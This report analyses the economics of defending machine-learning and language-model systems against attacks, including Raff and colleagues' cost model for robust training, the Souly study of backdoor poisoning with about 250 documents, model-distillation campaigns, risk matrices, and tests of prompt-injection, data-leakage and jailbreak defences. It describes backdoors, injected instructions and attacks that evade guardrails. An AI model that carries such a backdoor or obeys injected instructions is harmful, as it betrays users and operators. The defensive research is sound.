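$$z = \frac{c_a\,p\,A - d}{c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p}$$

Suppose ordinary training costs $1,000 and robust training costs 100 times as much, which adds $99,000. An ordinary error costs $1, and accuracy and the share of attacks stay the same as before.

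| Cost of an error under attack | Largest acceptable loss, ignoring training cost | Over 10 million predictions | Over 1 million predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.95 points | Not worth building | Not worth building |
| $10 | 8.7 points | 7.8 points | Not worth building |
| $100 | 47.7 points | 47.2 points | 42.8 points |

"Not worth building" means the company would lose money even if the robust model were as accurate as the ordinary one. A robust model is therefore hardest to justify for low-volume systems, unless each attack costs the company a great deal.

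The calculation favours robustness because it assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that none has any special effect on the robust one. If only a third of attacks on the ordinary model would succeed, as in the grey-box test, every figure in the column without training costs falls to a third, and the 8.7 points become 2.9. A company that finds robustness too expensive under the original assumptions can therefore be fairly confident in that answer, but one that finds it worthwhile should check how often attacks succeed in practice.

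### Judgements in place of measurements

Each of the nine cells describes p, z, the training premium and c_a in words such as "low" and "large", and none contains such calculations. Raff and colleagues explain in the caption that they inferred the entries from the scenario and their own judgement. In the 2025 version they add that the verdicts are for a "generic/average company" and that an attack they call impractical may be a real concern for a particular company. The first version, *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023), did not include this warning.

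The share of predictions that are attacks could reasonably be called "low" at 1, 0.1 or 0.01 per cent, but each share justifies a very different loss of accuracy. If an attack costs a hundred times as much as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss is 47.7 points at 1 per cent, 8.6 points at 0.1 per cent and 0.94 points at 0.01 per cent. Before training costs, a robust model that loses 5 points of accuracy is therefore worth using at 0.1 per cent but not at 0.01 per cent, and few companies know which figure is closer to their own.

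Four cells go further and multiply a probability of about zero by a cost marked "large" or "high" to get a risk of about zero. That result can't be justified without numbers. If there is one attack in every 100,000 predictions, the probability is close to zero, but if each attack costs $1 million, the expected loss is $10 per prediction.

The cost of an attack is just as uncertain. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan that a model approves by mistake. An honest borrower may repay it, or a court may recover the money, but a fraudster may already have moved it to a country that won't cooperate. They accept that the losses in the two cases can differ by orders of magnitude. In the table above, a difference that large was enough to change the answer from a clear no to a clear yes.

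Companies can at least estimate an upper limit for p, the share of predictions that involve an attack. Raff and colleagues recommend that every company carefully check a random sample of predictions, even if it doesn't fear attacks. If 3,000 checked predictions include no attacks, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the share was below 0.1 per cent. Lowering that limit to 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000 checked predictions, again with no attacks. The checkers must also be able to recognise attacks, and the share may jump once somebody finds a profitable one.

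The equation also fits only the evasion row well, because it treats an attack as one bad prediction among many. Poisoning happens once, before training, and can affect any number of later predictions. In model theft, each query is harmless by itself, and the damage comes from many queries together. The verdicts in those two rows depend on the arguments in the text much more than on the equation.

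### Cheaper defences outside the model

Most of the alternatives that Raff and colleagues prefer involve no machine learning. Against poisoning, they suggest cryptographically signing every training example and its label, so that any later tampering can be detected. An attacker then has to corrupt the data before it is labelled, or get hired as a labeller. Either way, only new data is at risk, and the company can go back to an older, clean version.

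A company can defend against inversion by merging rare categories into a single "other" category. This makes differential privacy work better because unusual records are the hardest to hide. The company can also keep its original data offline and work from a marked copy, so it can recognise its data if a thief uses it.

For evasion, the main advice is to restrict who gets predictions and when. Requiring a credit card or an access key helps if getting past that barrier is harder than attacking the model. Hand-written rules can back up the model's decision. Retraining every quarter makes an attack that took weeks to prepare obsolete, but a company that also chose robust training must pay for it four times a year. Knowing the customer also helps. For example, a translation service should look more closely at a user who seems to live in France but queries many language pairs, none of which include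 French.

The cost model shows why such measures can make a robust model unnecessary. Suppose one in 10,000 emails to the retailer's assistant contains hidden instructions, an ordinary error costs $2 and a successful attack costs $500. At 95 per cent accuracy, the retailer should accept a loss of up to 2.3 percentage points for a model that resists the instructions. If permission limits reduce the damage from a successful attack to $20, the acceptable loss falls below 0.1 percentage points, and hardly any robust model would be worth building. The limits save about 4.8 cents per email, so they are worthwhile if staff approvals and other running costs are lower than that.

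These defences also have drawbacks, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge, including inconvenience for users and extra work for staff. But a company can usually predict what a sign-up check or an approval step will do, which is harder with a retrained model. Robust training can also harm privacy or fairness, and the equation omits these harms.

### Eight cases and the exceptions

To test the grid, Raff and colleagues examined eight supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from MITRE ATLAS case studies. For each, they asked whether anyone would have a reason to carry it out and what would have stopped it.

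| Case | What happened | Remedy they favour |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Outsiders took the product apart and got malware past it | A robust model |
| Translation service | Academics copied one language pair | None needed |
| Face-recognition service | A badly configured server exposed training data and code | Offline archive, marked working data, less detailed answers; a robust model as a second line |
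| Patch on a hat | Researchers avoided face recognition | Image cropping, varying thresholds or a human check |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Outsiders built a copy and used it to find a way through | None in particular, since other filters still worked |
| Chinese tax office | Criminals used stolen photos and deepfakes | Registration in person and a signing key |
| Google search | Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying results | None needed |
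| Speaker verification | Researchers fooled a voice check | Accepting only registered devices |

The tax office attack is the clearest case of crime for profit, and it cost $77 million. It supports using defences outside the model, because the office did not need to rely on facial recognition to approve invoices. The translation case supports dismissing model theft. Such services cover over 100 languages, so copying every language pair would have meant repeating the attack more than 5,000 times.

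The Cylance case fits the grid badly. It is a white-box evasion attack, which the grid labels impractical, yet Raff and colleagues conclude that robust methods were one of the only viable defences. Antivirus companies put their product on home computers, where anyone can study it, so an attacker could gain white-box knowledge by buying a copy.

Eight cases are too few to show how common attacks are, especially as Raff and colleagues left out attacks carried out by hand. They found no black-box or grey-box poisoning. Their summary table lists two cases as white-box poisoning, but one is the hat, which is evasion, and the other is the exposed server, where nobody is known to have poisoned anything. They take the lack of poisoning cases as a sign that poisoning is difficult, but it could equally be that victims don't notice.

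Raff and colleagues also name organisations for which the grid understates the need for robust models. Governments face hostile states with the resources to try many attacks at once, and banks offer attackers a large reward. Commercially successful suppliers of models are exposed because compromising one supplier gives an attacker access to all its customers. Raff and colleagues advise all three to list their models and the plausible attacks on each, make the highest-risk models robust, and reduce the remaining risk by changing procedures. They advise everyone else to include robustness in their long-term plans, because they expect attacks on the model to eventually become the easiest way in as ordinary security improves.

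### Poisoning takes fewer documents than expected

The poisoning verdicts depend on the attacker having to alter a lot of data. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption for language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to create a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, in this case producing gibberish, that appears only when the input includes a particular trigger.

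The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Earlier work had assumed an attacker who controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which for that model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length, or roughly 600 times as many.

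The result also held for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. Souly and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter model a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones they needed. A company that fine-tunes on outsiders' text, such as the retailer, therefore can't count on a bigger archive to dilute the poison.

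Signatures don't help much here because they reveal tampering that happens after collection, and a malicious web page or email is already poisoned when it arrives. Raff and colleagues reply that a label from an honest worker would then limit the damage, but language models learn from raw text without labels. Going back to older data requires someone to notice the problem, and normal tests don't reveal a backdoor.

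The study does not show that such attacks are happening. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the full safety training that developers normally apply after the first stage. In one of their experiments, further training on clean data weakened a backdoor. They studied simple behaviours with a trigger, but the retailer fears false answers to all customers, which might take many more documents to produce.

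Calling poisoning "unrealistic" is therefore out of date for anyone who trains language models on text from strangers. It is still reasonable for a company that trains a small model on its own records and controls who labels them. The advice against a robust model has held up better than that description, since Souly and colleagues propose investigating data filtering, backdoor detection and further clean training, not the adversarial training whose cost Raff and colleagues estimated.

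### Large-scale copying of language models

Model theft has changed more. Developers routinely make smaller versions of their own models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A limit on each account would not have stopped this, because the average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could reach.

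In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). They named six companies and concluded that copying had significantly shortened those companies' development and reduced its cost. The same month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation whose operators used ordinary interactions with the models and did not break into OpenAI's systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users over two days in July, an average of fewer than four each.

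If the agencies are right, Raff and colleagues were wrong to assume that building a model is easier than copying one. Their translation example was misleading because a copier had to repeat the work for every language pair, whereas a general-purpose model offers coding, reasoning and much else through one interface. A copy may never be better than the original, as they argue, but one that is nearly as good and far cheaper is still worth having.

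However, the accusers are commercial rivals of the accused and the government of a rival country, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China rejects the claims. How much the copying helped is also unsettled, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats this as the core question about the February accusations. The volume of copying is good evidence that the copiers expected to gain, but it doesn't show how much they gained.

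Theft may not be "solvable" with differential privacy, the tool Raff and colleagues offer for the inversion row. It hides individual records but deliberately keeps the general patterns, which are what a copier wants, and they concede that it only slows theft down. The defences that companies now use are closer to Raff and colleagues' advice on evasion. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the US agencies recommend stronger identity checks and closer monitoring of accounts, and also suggest quietly sending suspected copiers to weaker models.

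Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early results that new methods have reduced the data copiers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. Anthropic controls how records of the model's reasoning move between accounts, blocks extraction attempts with a classifier, and bans or caps persistent abusers. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports a false positive rate below 0.1 per cent. The defences cost Anthropic significant revenue and led it to turn away trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

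OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which adaptive attacks tried to recover the model's hidden reasoning. They succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. The new safeguards include further training of the model as well as classifiers and access controls. Because OpenAI changed the model and the safeguards together, the figures don't show how much each change contributed.

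Even a 99 per cent reduction can leave a large operation with many exchanges. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, and 1 per cent of that is about 130,000, not far below the roughly 150,000 it attributed to DeepSeek's entire campaign. The new defences also mainly protect hidden reasoning, so copiers can still learn from ordinary answers. Tom's Hardware reports that copiers have also been buying conversation logs from legitimate accounts, which sign-up checks cannot prevent.

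### Which verdicts still hold

The two "realistic" verdicts on evasion have held up best. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks need fewer than 1,000 queries, which fits the view that query access is enough. "Solvable" still suits leaks of personal training data, where differential privacy's guarantee holds. That verdict was too optimistic for the theft of a valuable public model, which now takes constant and expensive effort to resist. An average company can probably still ignore theft, since few people want to copy a model that predicts one shop's sales. The developers reporting these campaigns are successful model suppliers, whom Raff and colleagues had already listed as exceptions.

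Whether "impractical" is the right entry in the white-box column depends on where the model runs. It is fair for a model on a well-defended server, but it was already wrong for antivirus software in 2023, and it is wrong for models whose weights anyone can download, including many of the leading Chinese models. If a company adapts one of those models, attackers already have most of the information they need.

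The grid also has no row for prompt injection, the retailer's most serious threat. Evasion is the nearest match, but a robust model in the grid is one that classifies altered inputs correctly, and the retailer's problem is that its assistant follows a stranger's instructions.

Anyone who reuses the grid should write the reason and the date beside each verdict. With a note such as "Unrealistic, because the attacker must alter a large share of the data (2023)", a reader in October 2025 would have known which cell to revise.

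## From likelihood scores to dollars: a return-on-control study

Many security teams decide which threats to treat by rating each one's likelihood and impact on short scales. They multiply the two ratings or look up the pair in a coloured grid, then start with the highest results. This likelihood-by-impact matrix needs no data, unlike the break-even formula of Raff and colleagues, and a team can fill one in during a meeting. But the ratings are ordinal, so multiplying them can put threats in the wrong order. A study from December 2025 replaces them with tested success rates and losses in dollars, which can be meaningfully multiplied, although several of its inputs are still guesses.

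### How teams make the scores

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, score threats to a healthcare system in which a language model answers questions using patient records and outside tools. They start with an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the steps toward it branching out below. For each harmful outcome, they find the easiest path through the tree and rate its likelihood from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain), based on the clinical knowledge and technical skill it requires. They rate impact from 1 (no clinical harm) to 5 (life-threatening harm or system-wide failure), then multiply the two ratings to get the score.

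| Outcome | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's data affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The tree itself helps with choosing defences. For example, it shows that indirect prompt injection and poisoning of a medical knowledge base both depend on the system accepting outside content unchecked, so one control could reduce both.

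The scores help less, because they reflect only the easiest path. Misdiagnosis scores 20 because any user can inject instructions without special access, so it would still score 20 if the hospital made it impossible to tamper with the model. If the hospital blocked injected instructions, attackers could still exploit badly managed sessions. Nagaraja and Bahsi rate that path 3 for an outsider and 4 for an insider, so the score would fall to 15 for an outsider and stay at 20 for an insider. The likelihood scale also measures how easy an attack is, not how often anyone tries it.

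*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) scores sets of defences directly, using CVSS, a standard 0-to-10 scale for the severity of software flaws. One attack path scores 7.5 with no added controls and 5.3 once defenders harden the step where the attack takes effect. Hardening the earlier steps as well costs more and still gives 5.3, because the score depends only on the harder of the two stages. The extra layer would matter whenever the other one failed, but the unchanged score could lead a reader to conclude that it is worthless.

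### Why the order can be wrong

Suppose a company divides likelihood into three bands, with breaks at 0.1 and 0.5, and impact into three bands, with breaks at $10,000 and $1 million. It numbers each set of bands from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two numbers to score a risk.

| | Probability | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat A | 0.09 | $950,000 | 1 × 2 = 2 | $85,500 |
| Threat B | 0.11 | $11,000 | 2 × 2 = 4 | $1,210 |

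Threat B scores twice as high as threat A, although its expected loss is about one seventieth as large. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) uses a three-by-three matrix in which products of 1 and 2 mean low risk, 3 and 4 medium, and 6 and 9 high, so A would be low and B medium. The paper uses the product only to look up a category, which is more careful than treating 4 as twice 2, but it would still rank the two threats in the wrong order.

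The ranking also depends on where the company sets the breaks between bands. If it moved the likelihood break from 0.1 to 0.08 and the impact break from $10,000 to $12,000, A would score 4 and B would score 2. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found this kind of instability when they varied the bands of a matrix, according to *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary of their work in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT.

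Five of the 30 oil-industry papers reviewed used scales on which 1 was the worst rating. The direction of a scale can reverse a ranking, although it should make no difference. For example, if 3 is the worst rating, a threat with low likelihood and high impact scores 1 × 3 = 3, and a threat that is medium on both scores 2 × 2 = 4, so the medium threat ranks as worse. If 1 is the worst rating, the scores are 3 × 1 = 3 and 2 × 2 = 4, but a lower score is now worse, so the high-impact threat ranks as worse.

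Scores are an even poorer guide to what a defence is worth. On the company's original bands, if a threat would cause a $900,000 loss, a control that cuts its probability from 0.4 to 0.2 saves $180,000 in expected loss but leaves the score at 4. A control that cuts the probability from 0.11 to 0.09 saves only $18,000 but halves the score. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, concluded that nobody can allocate resources effectively from such categories. Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 per cent.

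Matrices do worst when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common. In an example from Cox, frequency equals a constant minus severity, and a two-by-two matrix sorts the hazards. If the constant is 0.75 and both scales are divided at 0.5, a hazard with severity 0.35 has frequency 0.40. Both values are in the low half, so the matrix rates the risk low, and their product is 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.1 has frequency 0.65, so the matrix rates it medium, although the product is only 0.065. Every medium risk in this example is smaller than every low one, so ranking them at random would be more accurate. AI threats may well follow this pattern, since offensive replies are common and cheap while a breach of customer records is rare and expensive.

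*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats another of Cox's examples, which uses a US military standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the top frequency rating, so the 10-pound spill gets the higher risk score, even though the one-ounce leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week.

The people who fill in the matrix add their own errors. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) summarizes criticisms by Douglas Hubbard, who later wrote *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (2010) with Dylan Evans. Hubbard found that 75 per cent of answers on a five-point scale are 3 or 4, so a one-point change can move a threat far up or down the list. All four likelihood ratings in the healthcare table are 3 or 4. People also interpret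 words such as "likely" differently, even after reading a definition.

### The case for keeping matrices

Defenders of matrices mostly value them for prompting discussion. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, writes that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating, and that matrices keep a workshop on track. When Bratvold presented the criticisms to an industry audience, some engineers replied that matrices are good communication tools despite their flaws. Bratvold answered that they lead to "the wrong conversation", according to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*.

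In two online experiments with 2,699 people, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) found that risk matrices do not always communicate risk better than plain text (*How People Understand Risk Matrices*). According to *The Risk Matrix*, a Winton Centre leaflet on the research, people using a common design got only 7 of 18 comparisons between risks right.

Matrices did better in a test on real data. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, built one for 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated, the condition Cox had warned about. Risks in the low category differed by a factor of 1,000, but every risk rated medium was larger than every risk rated low. Vatanpour and colleagues produced a reversal only by adding invented data points from a curve fitted to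 the real ones. They advise using matrices to inform decisions but not drive them.

Their matrix had logarithmic bands, each ten times as high as the one below, and most of the real risks were far apart. A security team could reasonably use such a matrix to separate trivial threats from serious ones, but would need better figures to choose between two defences against the serious ones. Hubbard does accept scoring systems based on real measurements and checked against outcomes, and cites evidence that simple weighted scores can beat doctors' intuition.

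### Putting a price on each attack

In *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025) built a question-answering service and attacked it with and without defences. The service uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it looks up relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. The documents were 100,000 lines of made-up names and social security numbers. The attacker had black-box access.

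Most of the attacks came from *garak* (2024), a testing tool with ready-made probes, each designed to expose one kind of weakness. Moulton and colleagues wrote the probe for personal data themselves. They based the loss figures on IBM's 2024 report on the cost of data breaches.

| Attack class | What the attacker tries to do | Attempts | Lowest, most likely and highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data leakage | Get the stored records | 50 | $5,000, $50,000, $500,000 |
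| Latent injection | Plant instructions in retrieved text | 160 | $1,000, $20,000, $200,000 |
| Direct prompt injection | Override the model's instructions in a user's message | 500 | $1,000, $10,000, $150,000 |
| Attack generation | Cause failures with prompts written by another model | 25 | $500, $5,000, $100,000 |
| Divergence | Make the model repeat text the attacker supplies | 180 | $100, $1,000, $10,000 |

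The study repeated the attacks with each of three controls in place. Access control uses the attributes of the user and the request to decide which documents the service may retrieve. Redaction uses Microsoft's Presidio software to replace names and other sensitive details in retrieved documents before the model reads them. The guardrail, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, checks each finished answer against a set of rules and can substitute a safe reply.

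The study turns the number of successful attacks, s, out of n attempts into a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2). This formula, Laplace's rule of succession, never gives exactly 0 or 1, which is sensible because 50 failures do not prove that attempt 51 will fail. The three loss figures define a triangular distribution, in which losses near the most likely value are the most common and the probability falls in a straight line towards each end. A computer then simulates 10,000 attacks of each class. Each simulated attack succeeds or fails at random according to the probability, and a success draws a loss from the triangle. The average is the expected loss, and the return on a control follows from it:

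$$\text{return on control} = \frac{\text{expected loss without the control} - \text{expected loss with it}}{\text{cost of the control}}$$

A control breaks even at a return of 1.

The expected losses are easy to check by hand. All 50 attempts to get personal data from the unprotected service succeeded, so the probability is 51/52, or 0.98. The mean of a triangular distribution is the sum of its three figures divided by three, which gives $185,000 here. Multiplying the two gives about $181,000, close to the simulation's result of $181,223.

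The simulation is more useful for estimating the chance of an extreme loss. With these inputs, an attempt to get personal data has about an 18 per cent chance of costing more than $300,000 if the service is unprotected, and about 0.3 per cent with redaction. This matters to a company that could survive the average loss but not a much larger one.

### What each control saved

Each cell in the upper part of the table gives the number of successful attacks and the expected loss.

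| | No control | Access control | Redaction | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data leakage | 50; $181,223 | 0; $3,157 | 0; $3,685 | 50; $180,077 |
| Latent injection | 160; $73,310 | 18; $8,856 | 160; $73,043 | 160; $73,048 |
| Direct prompt injection | 500; $53,718 | 0; $94 | 500; $53,682 | 500; $53,613 |
| Attack generation | 1; $2,598 | 2; $3,838 | 0; $1,208 | 1; $2,624 |
| Divergence | 138; $2,863 | 146; $3,021 | 138; $2,807 | 143; $2,894 |
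| Total expected loss | $313,712 | $18,966 | $134,425 | $312,256 |
| Return on control | | 9.83 | 5.97 | 0.05 |

Access control removed about 94 per cent of the expected loss. Redaction removed more than half, nearly all of it from personal data leakage. The guardrail removed almost nothing in the configuration tested. Moulton and colleagues suggest that broader rules or checks earlier in the process might improve it. A social security number has a fixed format that a rule could match, so the 50 leaks in 50 attempts probably reflect the rules used more than the limits of guardrails in general.

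A likelihood-by-impact matrix would have hidden much of this. Under the worked example's bands, access control raises the score for attack generation from 2 (low) to 4 (medium), because one more success in 25 attempts increases the probability from 0.074 to 0.111. The expected loss rises by only $1,240. With access control in place, personal data leakage scores 2 (low) and divergence scores 3 (medium), although their expected losses are almost equal.

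### The same price for every control

Moulton and colleagues gave every control the same cost of $30,000 a year, so that differences in return would reflect only differences in protection. That is reasonable for an experiment, but it means the returns rank the controls by loss avoided, not by value for money. Redaction would overtake access control if redaction cost less than about $18,200 a year, or if access control cost more than about $49,300, with the other control still at $30,000.

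Even with real prices, the control with the highest return is not always the best choice. If redaction cost $10,000, its return would be 17.9 and it would save the company about $169,000 after costs. Access control at $30,000 has a lower return but saves about $265,000 after costs, which redaction could not match even if it were free. A company choosing between the two should therefore compare savings after costs. Return is more useful for spreading a limited budget over many controls that address separate problems.

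Access control and redaction prevent the same leaks, so their combined savings of $474,033 come to more than the whole loss. Once access control is in place, only $18,966 of expected loss is left, so no second control at $30,000 could pay for itself, even though redaction's return of 5.97 makes it look like an excellent purchase. In *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, Cox (2009) makes the general argument that when the benefits of different measures are correlated, working down a ranked list fails to get the most risk reduction for the money, and recommends choosing a whole portfolio at once. Doing that here would require testing the controls in combination, but Moulton and colleagues tested each one alone.

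### How often attacks happen

The returns are calculated from annual costs and a total expected loss of $313,712 from one attempt in each of the five attack classes. A return of 9.83 therefore applies to a company that faces exactly one of each per year. If it faced one of each every ten years, access control would return 0.98 and redaction 0.60, so neither would be worth buying.

Multiplying by a higher frequency doesn't work well either. With one attempt of each class per month, the unprotected company would lose almost $3.8 million a year, but only if leaking the same records a second time costs as much as the first. The classes are also unlikely to be equally common. Any user can type a direct prompt injection, while latent injection requires getting text into the documents that the service retrieves.

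Raff and colleagues' formula needs the share of predictions that are attacks, which companies rarely know. Calculating return on control requires a similar unknown, the frequency of attacks. Where records are scarce, experts can provide a range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses experts' three-point estimates of each quantity and combines them by simulation. In a companion study of cyberattacks that use AI, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates with confidence intervals. If experts thought a company would face each kind of attack between once in 20 years and twice a year, the return on access control would range from 0.5 to 20. The company would then need better information about attack frequency before buying anything.

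### What access control did in the test

Moulton and colleagues describe access control in two ways. In the methods section, they model it by making the personal records unreachable and leaving the rest of the process unchanged. In the results section, they describe a service that checks the user and the request before passing anything to the model, and denies or rewrites any request that fails the check.

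The difference matters because attack classes other than personal data leakage account for $116,680 of the $294,746 in losses that access control appears to prevent, or about 40 per cent.

Making the records unreachable explains why the leaks stopped. It doesn't explain why direct prompt injection fell from 500 successes to none, since the attacker's message would still reach the model. Blocking requests would explain that drop, but it should also have reduced divergence, which rose slightly. With no documents to retrieve, the service may have answered directly, using a prompt assembled differently from the one the attacks had succeeded against. The study did not test this. Until someone does, a buyer can rely on the leakage result much more than on the injection results.

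The test also had no legitimate users, so a service that hid its records from everyone would score as well as one that showed them to the right people. Moulton and colleagues explicitly assume that such controls can reduce failures without making the service less useful. Suppose access control wrongly refused 10 per cent of 100,000 legitimate requests a year, at a cost of $5 each. Its annual cost would rise from $30,000 to $80,000 and its return would fall to 3.7, before counting any added delay or computation.

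The test had no employee with permission to read the records. Real access control also has to give some people that permission, and an employee who has it could still be the victim of a hidden instruction.

### A small model and standard probes

The model had 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and every attack in three of the five classes succeeded against it. Stronger models resist more attacks, which leaves less loss for a control to prevent. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it operates a computer succeed 8 per cent of the time on the first attempt. If latent injection succeeded at that rate, its expected loss would be about $5,900 instead of $73,310. At one attempt a year, a $30,000 control would then cost more than the latent-injection losses it prevented.

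The probes could also make the controls look better than they are. Each family of probes ran once per control, and those from garak used its standard settings, although the paper's conclusion refers to evolving attack techniques. Nobody adjusted the attacks to get past access control or redaction, as a determined attacker would. A success in the test means only that a detector flagged the model's output. The study assumes that a successful direct injection costs $53,667 on average, but the actual loss would depend on what the service can do besides answer questions.

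### False precision

Random noise makes a return such as 9.83 less precise than its two decimal places suggest, as the guardrail's return of 0.05 shows. The guardrail stopped no attacks in any class, and divergence attacks succeeded five more times with it than without it. Its return is very slightly below zero when the averages are calculated by hand. The apparent saving of $1,456 comes from the random draws, since even with 10,000 simulated attacks, the average loss from personal data leakage alone has an error of roughly $1,100. In that class, access control and redaction have returns of 5.94 and 5.89, although both stopped all 50 attempts.

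The small number of attempts has a larger effect. The $3,157 that remains for personal data leakage under access control comes entirely from Laplace's rule, because none of the 50 attacks succeeded. With 500 failed attempts, the same calculation would give about $370. If the 50 attempts were a fair sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 6 per cent, for an expected loss of about $11,000.

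The loss figures matter most. The highest loss contributes $167,000 of the $185,000 average for personal data leakage, yet it is the figure that a company is least likely to have seen in its own records. Changing it, with everything else as in the study, gives these returns:

| Highest loss from a leak | Access control | Redaction |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 7.1 | 3.3 |
| $500,000 (used in the study) | 9.8 | 6.0 |
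| $1 million | 15.2 | 11.3 |

Access control stays ahead throughout, so the order is much more reliable than the numbers, at least while the two cost the same. It would be fairer to report the results as about 10, about 6 and about zero than as 9.83, 5.97 and 0.05. These estimates are more useful than a score of 20 in a hospital's matrix because a company can replace any input it doubts, such as the price, the frequency or the highest loss, and see whether its choice changes.

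## A scorecard for jailbreak guardrails

Moulton and colleagues tested one guardrail with one set of rules, and it saved almost nothing. That result is little help to a company that has many guardrails to choose from and no loss figures for a simulation. In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared 13 guardrail configurations without needing prices or attack frequencies. They measured the security, efficiency and utility of each configuration, put the measurements on a common scale and averaged them into one score. The measurements are useful, but the score depends partly on choices unrelated to how well a guardrail works.

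### Five metrics and one total

All 13 configurations are meant to stop jailbreaks. Some check the user's prompt before the model answers and others check the answer, so one product can appear twice, labelled "Pre" and "Post". Wang and colleagues ran nine attacks from five classes against each configuration.

Security has two metrics, the attack success rate and the pass rate. The pass rate is the share of attempts that get past the guardrail. If an attempt gets past the guardrail but the model refuses it, it counts toward the pass rate but not the attack success rate.

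The other three metrics cover efficiency, which is the overhead a guardrail adds, and utility, which is how little it interferes with ordinary users. The false positive rate measures utility.

These metrics come in different units, so Wang and colleagues rescale each one to run from 0 to 1 before averaging. For a metric on which lower is better, the usual formula is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{worst} - \text{value}}{\text{worst} - \text{best}}$$

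where "worst" and "best" are the highest and lowest values among the guardrails in the comparison. The best guardrail on each metric gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The total is the plain average of the five scores, which gives security 40 per cent of the weight, since it has two metrics out of five.

Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, has the highest total.

### Nine attacks in one average

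One of the nine attacks is an adaptive multi-turn attack, which runs over several messages and changes according to the replies. Every attempt gets past Prompt Guard, the top-ranked guardrail, and the attack succeeds 91 per cent of the time, the same rate as with no guardrail.

GuardReasoner (Pre) has the lowest average attack success rate of the 13, at 13.5 per cent, yet the same attack succeeds against it 92 per cent of the time. If the average weights the nine attacks equally, the other eight succeed only about 4 per cent of the time on average. The overall average therefore describes none of the attacks well. A company would see a 13.5 per cent success rate if exactly one attempt in nine were adaptive, but about 48 per cent if half were.

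A guardrail's average score across attacks is a fair forecast for a service whose users paste in jailbreaks they recently saw, provided the test attacks resemble those jailbreaks. It is a poor forecast for a service with a determined attacker, because someone who finds that eight attacks fail and the ninth works will keep using the ninth and tell others.

In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested 15 defences at IBM and also found that performance varied widely with the style of jailbreak. Protect AI's detector caught 22 per cent of the attacks in one group of datasets and 55 per cent in another. SmoothLLM, which makes several altered copies of each prompt to disrupt an attack, works mainly against one style.

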